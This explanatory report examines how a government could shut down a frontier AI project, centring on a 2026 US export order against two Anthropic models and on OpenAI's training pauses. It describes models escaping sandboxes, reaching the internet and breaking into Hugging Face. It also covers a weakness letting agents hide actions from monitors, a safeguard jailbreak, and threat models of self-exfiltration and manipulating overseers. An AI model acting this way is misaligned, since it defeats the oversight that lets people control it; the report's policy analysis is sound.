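# Would a Government Shut Down a Dangerous AI Project on National Security Grounds, and Who Would Decide?

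## What the question asks and what a shutdown could mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Private companies build these models, and in the United States they work under very little binding federal regulation. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) could identify only one such rule aimed at frontier development, an executive order by President Biden that his successor had already revoked. Governments still have reasons to take an interest. A model that finds forgotten flaws in critical software is useful to attackers as well as defenders. A model might also help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers could also lose control of a model, meaning that it acts outside what its developer intended or authorised and the developer does not promptly stop it. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department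 order prompted by a worry about hacking led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take two of them offline for 18 days.

Whether a government would shut down a dangerous AI project is four questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all of them. Could the state do it, given where the computers are and who holds copies of the model? Would the law allow it? Would the state's leaders choose to do it, given what they want and fear? And who would sign the order?

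It is hard to say whether the government could, in practice, shut down a dangerous AI project, or would have the political will to do so. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that no single switch exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs across many of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the likely legal basis of the June order plausible but the facts behind it unclear, and he thought Congress would have to write a proper framework if such orders were to continue. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) recounted that when a columnist asked Vice President Vance in 2025 whether the government could really step in against an out-of-control AI, he answered, "I don't know," and wondered whether China would pause if the United States did.

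Even "the government" referred to different bodies in two cases in the same month. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its order on 12 June. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

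### What there is to stop

A shutdown order can target the training run, the model weights, the company's internal use of a model, the service it sells, the computing power or the staff. An order against one of these often does not stop the others.

Stopping a training run, the long computation that produces a model, prevents that model from being completed. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the danger can begin before the run is over, because a sufficiently powerful model might copy itself off the company's hardware or manipulate the people who oversee it. A state that waits until launch to act would be too late for this kind of risk. An incident in September 2026 partly resembled what she describes. An OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. OpenAI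 said that it contained the incident, and limited internet access is much less serious than a model running uncontrolled on someone else's servers.

Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a company serves a model over the internet, the weights stay on its own servers and customers receive only answers. Rozenshtein concluded that a control on exporting only the weights would therefore not affect ordinary foreign users, but would restrict the company's own foreign employees.

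Internal use is the part of an AI project that outsiders see least. A company can run a model for its own research months before selling it, or never sell it. Hastings-Woodhouse lists risks that exist even when the model has no customers: thieves may steal the weights, the developers may misuse the model, or the model may speed up AI research until people can no longer follow what is going on.

The public service, by contrast, is easy to turn off. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the Commerce letter. But an order still has to make clear whether it covers a product or the model underneath it. Fable and Mythos run on the same underlying model, but Fable is for the general public and Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Withdrawing Fable alone would have left the version with fewer safeguards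 in use.

Computing power is the physical part, and many people who think about control start there. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* quotes a report by academic and industry researchers that calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that officials can find a large data centre, keep someone from buying the chips, and count them. Very little of that is true of a file of weights. Control over computing power is weaker when the chips and the person using them are in different countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely in data centres elsewhere. The Commerce Department did not announce a rule against this until November 2026, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia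 fallout* (2026).

After a shutdown, the staff would know how to rebuild the project. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Rozenshtein noted that this kind of control may lock out some of the researchers who could fix the fault that alarmed the government. If a government instead closes a company altogether, the researchers can take what they know to another employer, possibly abroad.

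### From a request to a takeover

A shutdown order is a binding state order that stops all or part of a model's training, internal use or release. Governments also have gentler and harsher tools, and the full range runs from an informal request to a takeover when ranked by how much force each measure puts on the company. The ranking would be quite different if it were based on how much danger each measure removes.

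An informal request has no legal force, so nothing stops unless the company agrees. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed and calls the arrangement voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's situation. There is some reason to doubt that the agreement was voluntary, because the government had just forced Anthropic to pull two models. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that order came only after Anthropic had refused a request. A company that knows this history will know that refusing a request could lead to an order.

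Delaying a release keeps a finished model from the public for a while, but training and internal use continue. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework that could work this way. Companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* quotes the clause stating that nothing in the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

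With limited access, some customers get the model and others don't. GPT-5.6 went to around 20 companies at first, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. The difference matters because a government that approves each customer is running something close to a licensing system without a statute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have thought the government was approving customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quoted him as disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers", though he said he had no objection to extensive safety testing. A government can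 also use limited access to ease a harsher restriction. Two weeks after the June order, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations.

A licence requirement is the first binding measure on the scale. The company needs the state's permission for a specified activity but can carry on with everything else as before. In American export control, the quickest version is the "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it now needs an export licence, without a public rulemaking. Such a letter formally covers only exports, but its practical effect can be much wider. Because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, a ban on foreign access became a ban on access for all users.

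Recall withdraws a model that is already in use. If the developer hosts the model, recall is simple because the company only has to stop answering customers' requests. The weights stay where they were, and the company can keep using them internally unless the order forbids that too. It can also restore the service quickly, so a mistaken recall is fairly easy to correct.

None of this works once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Each download is a complete copy that runs on the holder's own machines without connecting to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Deleting the original file only prevents new downloads from the developer. Holders can also modify the model and build it into products under other names. Two Republican House committee chairmen encountered this problem when they investigated Chinese models in American business. According to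 Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their report found that such models were widespread and that the extent of their use was difficult to track. One company they examined, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, had built its flagship model on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

A state can still forbid the use of open weights where it has control. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes orders that US agencies issued in October 2026 to exclude and remove products by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, from federal procurement. The civilian version of the order also covered products that others had developed with DeepSeek's models. These orders protect federal systems, but everyone else can keep running their copies, and the state would have to find those copies to enforce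 a general ban on possession.

Halting training stops the next model but doesn't affect existing ones. Developers save copies of a model during training, and even a half-trained copy may be capable enough to use. An order only to stop training would still let the company run the latest saved copy. Officials also can't halt a run they don't know about. Biden's order, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of planned runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps in the computation). Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even then, companies never had to carry out particular tests or report particular capabilities.

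Cutting off computing power goes further, since training, internal use and public service all need chips. The simplest way is to have a data centre disconnect the customer. A more elaborate way is to build the control into the hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should need a valid "operating license" to run. Versions of the technology exist, according to Axios, but they would need hardening against determined attempts to get round them, and the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the cutting-edge ones carried the mechanism. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a third way, in which the President might use the Defense Production Act, a statute on supplies for national defence, to claim so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would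 in effect be a ban, though she adds that experts dispute whether it is feasible. With any of these methods, the weights would survive in storage, as would any copies on chips that the state doesn't control.

Seizing the weights takes a model out of use only if officials take or destroy every copy, including backups, and they can seldom be sure they have found them all. If they only take a copy, the company still has the original and can carry on. Seizure also leaves the government with a model that it considers dangerous and can run.

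A takeover is the most forceful thing a government can do to an AI company. The state takes control of the project and decides, instead of the company, whether it continues. The work may stop, but it may also carry on or speed up.

### One company under each measure

Suppose an American company sells access to a public model, while its engineers use a stronger model that no customer has seen. It is also training a successor in a single run across two data centres, one in Texas and one in Quebec, and each site keeps saved copies of the partly trained model. Suppose also that only the US government acts, the first three measures concern the launch of the stronger model, and the company obeys.

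| Measure | Public model | Stronger internal model | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Stays on sale | Engineers go on using it; the company postpones the launch | Goes on |
| Delayed release | Stays on sale | Engineers go on using it; customers wait | Goes on |
| Limited access | Stays on sale | Engineers go on using it; approved customers join them | Goes on |
| Licence for all foreign access | Foreign users lose it; everyone does if the company cannot tell them apart | Foreign engineers lose it | Foreign staff lose access; sending weights to Quebec needs a licence |
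| Recall of the public model | Goes offline | Engineers go on using it | Goes on |
| Halt to training | Stays on sale | Engineers go on using it | Stops at both sites |
| Cutting off power to the Texas chips | Goes offline unless Quebec can serve it | Goes offline unless Quebec can run it | Texas stops; Quebec may continue on a smaller scale |
| Seizure of all weights in Texas | Goes offline unless a copy exists elsewhere | Goes offline unless a copy exists elsewhere | Texas loses its saved copies; Quebec keeps its own |
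| Takeover | The state decides | The state decides | The state decides, with Canada's cooperation for Quebec |

Five of the nine measures let the engineers keep using the stronger model as before. That may be fine if the worry is that strangers will use the model to break into power stations, but those five measures don't address the worry that the model itself is out of control. The recall, which would get the most press coverage, removes the weaker of the two finished models.

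The Quebec site limits only some of the measures the US could take. US officials can order the company's directors to halt the run at both sites, and the directors have strong reason to comply because they are subject to American courts. But the order works in Quebec only if the directors obey it, since US officials cannot enter the building there and disconnect the machines without the Canadian government's help. Canada could close the Quebec site on its own authority, but the run might continue in Texas.

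### When the company stops itself

OpenAI paused its own work twice in the late summer of 2026 without a government order. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain a model under test). The September pause came after a research model reached the internet. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had halted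 external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In one respect, these pauses went further than the June order, which, as Anthropic described it, concerned access to two finished models. OpenAI's September pause covered training and internal use, which outsiders can hardly see, let alone stop.

OpenAI chose the trigger, scope and length of its pause, and judged whether the repairs were good enough to start again. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes. Unlike a voluntary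 pause, a state order leaves someone outside the company to decide when the danger is over, and makes resuming early an offence. A voluntary pause also doesn't bind the company's competitors.

Companies can act faster than any government. A ministry takes days to prepare a letter, and a runaway agent can do its damage in an afternoon. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a procedure in which an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it made that claim already knowing how the breach happened. Anthropic reports that, of 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells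 a more precise tool that blocks an agent's credentials, so that an operator can halt a single request or a whole company account.

If a model is misbehaving right now, then, the developer has the practical means to turn it off, and a shutdown order is mostly an instruction to do so. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government-run project, technical staff as well as the leadership can trigger an emergency pause, and work moves to its next stage only after the team has made the case that doing so is safe.

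### The American offices involved

The President directs the executive branch. In autumn 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report to him on AI risks within 120 days (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The Commerce Department houses BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was recently renamed CAISSI to fit the new term. CAISSI has 10 million dollars a year and no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

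The June executive order assigned work to several departments (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The Treasury heads a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, protects military systems, and as a large customer it can also exclude a supplier from its business. The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence and code-breaking service, determines which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The Department of Homeland Security protects civilian government networks through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

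Congress writes the statutes that all these offices depend on. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Courts can suspend or overturn what the executive does, and Anthropic was already challenging an earlier Pentagon blacklisting in court when the June order arrived. States can regulate companies that operate on their territory. In November 2026 California's government published a proposal for emergency orders that would halt a model immediately, with judges reviewing the matter afterwards. The state has no such power today and would need legislation to get it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

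## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had said that their predecessor, Mythos Preview, could find severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. From April, Anthropic limited that model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers learned to find the same flaws. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards to stop customers from using its hacking ability.

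These safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks like part of an attack. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would still reach only harmless material, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) can therefore work without yielding anything dangerous. Anthropic and the administration later argued about whether this one had yielded anything dangerous.

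The US government had tested Fable before the launch, as Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the statement, officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report, went further, citing unnamed "people close to the matter" who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters much the same, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But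 in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that the government had known about the release and had not objected. So there is good evidence for the testing and much less for the approval. It is also unclear what approval would have meant, since the executive order of 2 June gave no office the power to stop a release.

### Amazon's report

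Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least 13 billion dollars in Anthropic, told Anthropic first. Accounts differ on how the finding then reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday 11 June during a White House call on an unrelated subject. Officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and the two men spoke the same day. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions said that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon would not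 discuss any of this and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Herrera and Nolan's sources added that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. If he did, it was the administration that turned a general warning into a case against one developer. An official told Axios that the administration singled out Anthropic because no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

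The finding sounds modest as Anthropic describes it. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they had found.

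### Friday 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent discussed the model with Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials. Politico's account of the rest of the day relies mainly on three unnamed officials. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. They urged him to take Fable down and work with the government on a fix. Amodei thought they had misunderstood the finding. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

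Anthropic's side and the White House describe the afternoon differently. A person on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. A senior White House official told Politico that the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to the company replied that the government had not begged or even asked, and had only given the deadline.

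Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. According to Axios, an official set the deadline by phone before any order existed. It would have expired at about 2.30 p.m., and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21. Officials could have kept pressing during those nearly three hours, and Anthropic could have given way, so the two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. They still conflict on whether the company could have kept Fable on sale while repairing it. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model, but security experts told the Financial Times that this type of fix would take weeks. If they were right, Anthropic could not have fixed the model that afternoon, so in practice it was being told to withdraw it.

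### What Lutnick ordered

Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter to the company. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the main demand as a ban on giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a repost of a trade press article, Anthropic had to apply for export licences through the ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

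Lutnick cited as his authority the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on items that might end up with foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the Act's power to impose interim controls. It is doubtful whether export law covers a model that customers use only over the internet. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, but Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details. Officials told the company about the jailbreak concern orally.

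The letter led to a shutdown for everyone because of the American rule on "deemed exports". If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner, even on American soil, the law counts this as sending the technology to the foreigner's home country. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a Canadian student in Ohio ask Fable for help with an essay. The company could not sort its users by nationality, and any mistake could bring penalties, so the only safe way to obey was to switch the models off for all customers. Anthropic had done so by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

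Lutnick had not literally ordered that. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose to remove the models from the market completely". That is formally correct, but officials had spent the afternoon asking for this result, so it probably did not surprise them. Export control was still a clumsy way to get it. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that the export control cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their own defences.

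The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 users far more of the hacking ability. Officials may have been worried about who those users were. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

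Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that supports the same conclusion. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released. If that is true, at least one agency had already decided that controls were needed, so the administration didn't go from no concern to a worldwide ban in a day.

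The administration's stated policy gave little reason to expect the order. Just Security contrasted it with the administration's previously vocal "hands off" approach to export restrictions. In July 2025 Trump had set up a programme to promote exports of American AI, with faster licence reviews for selected companies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). His executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence on two of them without a review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that there had been no such review and said that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. An administration's general dislike of AI regulation is therefore poor evidence that it will leave a particular model alone.

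The order is weaker evidence of how the government would treat other kinds of danger. The officials who spoke to the press feared that hackers or foreign intelligence services might misuse the models. None of them alleged that a model was acting outside anyone's control. Lutnick also didn't restrict training, so Anthropic could keep building a successor while the two finished models were offline. The order was also easy to enforce, because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, and the company obeyed the same evening, though it objected publicly.

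### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks gave the fullest statement of the government's case in a post on X on Saturday 13 June. He is one of the few named sources in this story, but he was setting out what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, not describing calls he had taken part in, according to the post shown in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the guardrails that separate Fable from the full abilities of Mythos. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused." Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so he could not see how "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" could fail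 to be serious (New Kerala, 2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws Fable found were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. By the end of the month, Anthropic had tested this more thoroughly and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack.

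Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But the tests are easy to repeat, and officials had Amazon's findings and access to the same rival models. Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But a White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof". The official did not say what the agency had found, so this claim is hard to weigh.

 

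The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was describing what this jailbreak had let anyone do, which was very little. Sacks was thinking about the model behind the safeguards, which Anthropic rated above all but the most skilled human hackers. A minor jailbreak can be the first sign of a more serious one, and Anthropic had conceded that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official worried about that could reasonably withdraw the model first and investigate afterwards.

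Applying this reasoning to every strong model with a narrow jailbreak would stop essentially all new releases, as Anthropic said, because no developer can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak. The administration avoided that result by treating Mythos as a class of its own. Critics attributed this to a grudge, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute. Sacks denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly presented the episode as proof that the Pentagon had been right.

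### How the models came back

Over the weekend Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, spent hours on calls with Lutnick and Cairncross, and the company sent senior research and safeguards staff to Washington, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). They met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly discussing a shared way of judging which jailbreaks are dangerous, a more achievable goal. Meanwhile, members of the House sent the department questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

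Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained under the full restriction. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the worry is about who is using a model. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and officials could check each name on such a list, which they could not do with Fable's customers.

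On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations while the company negotiated access for its other Glasswing partners.

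The technical change was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Customers got a slightly worse product and very little extra safety if Anthropic was right that the technique yielded only ordinary defensive work. If the administration was right, the classifier closed one route to a dangerous ability, though Anthropic expects people to find others.

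Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers work alongside the government's testers. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others could discover the technique. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, since Haiku could do the same.

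Anthropic called its proposed industry standard voluntary, but Lutnick attached a threat to the company's commitments. In their Reuters report on his letter of 30 June, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He therefore gained some influence over models that did not yet exist, through a letter to one company. Anthropic had said on the first night that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process, but it did not get one.

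### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI also agreed, more quietly, to limit GPT-5.6, which it had previewed to the government. The limited release came on 26 June, the day Lutnick gave partial permission for Mythos 5. For a few days, both companies' strongest new models were available only to customers on a short list known to the government.

The two companies had reached that position in different ways. Anthropic had to withdraw a product from people who were already using it and faced criminal penalties if it refused, whereas OpenAI postponed a launch, so no customer lost anything, and it faced no formal penalty. The request could also cover more people than the order, because Lutnick's letter formally restricted only foreign persons, while the White House could ask OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from most Americans as well and needed no statute to do so.

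Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and the "strongest path to broader availability". OpenAI went along with the request, which fits a prediction from the morning after the Anthropic order, when a person familiar with the matter told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House." An official said at the time that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release. Officials have not said whether they thought GPT-5.6 had reached that level, but they treated it as though it had.

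## What a government has to judge dangerous

The officials behind the June order feared that criminals or foreign spies would misuse Anthropic's models. A state may also fear that a thief or foreign government might obtain a model, that the developer might lose control of it, or that the company might refuse to let the state use it as it wishes. Officials may regard such a refusal as a threat even when the model works perfectly.

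People use "national security" to cover all four dangers, but they call for different measures. Taking a public model offline keeps criminals from using it, but thieves could still steal the weights. Halting a training run might help when a developer is losing control of a model, but it would be useless when a company refuses to serve the army, because the army wants to use the model.

### Misuse and theft

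Misuse is the danger officials know best. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported in *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to numerous attacks in which hackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. The agency said in its alert of 30 November 2026 that these tools let attackers work faster and against more targets, but don't give them new techniques. According to a Washington Post report relayed by the Czech site natoaktual.cz, fear of misuse was behind the limits on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

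Theft is harder for a government to act on, partly because the victim may keep quiet. A hacker broke into OpenAI in April 2023, and the company's executives told neither the public nor the FBI. They assumed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. The hacker apparently got nothing as valuable as a model in development. Even if he had stolen a model, closing OpenAI would have been a strange response, since it would have left him with the only working copy. A government that fears theft has more reason to make the company guard its weights better than to close it.

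### The company that said no

In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens the security of government systems. The designation restricts federal use of the supplier's products, and officials typically apply it to foreign threats, according to MeriTalk. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, which filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

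The dispute was also personal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, wrote on social media that Anthropic's chief executive was "a liar" with "a god-complex", as Rasser (2026) recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department.

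An army that builds a model into its planning can reasonably worry about discovering in a crisis that the supplier forbids a use it needs. But the usual remedy is to buy from another supplier, and Hegseth went well beyond that by putting pressure on Anthropic's other customers.

The government's complaint was about the company's terms, and its later behaviour suggests that it still wanted the product. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that, about two months after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies bypass the designation and adopt Anthropic's newest models. Goldman's (2026) *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* recounts that Trump told CNBC the company was "shaping up". The White House and the Pentagon may have disagreed. Even so, it is hard to believe that the administration as a whole thought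 Anthropic's models unsafe to use while some of its staff were looking for a way to use them.

The designation also did not shut anything down. Anthropic could still train models, use them internally and sell them to the public. When a government objects that a company won't serve it, a shutdown order would deprive it of the service it wants, so it is more likely to punish the company commercially or try to take control of the model.

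### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of models it was testing. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its public models have to measure the test models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox to keep the test models off the internet. A research model built only for internal use caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

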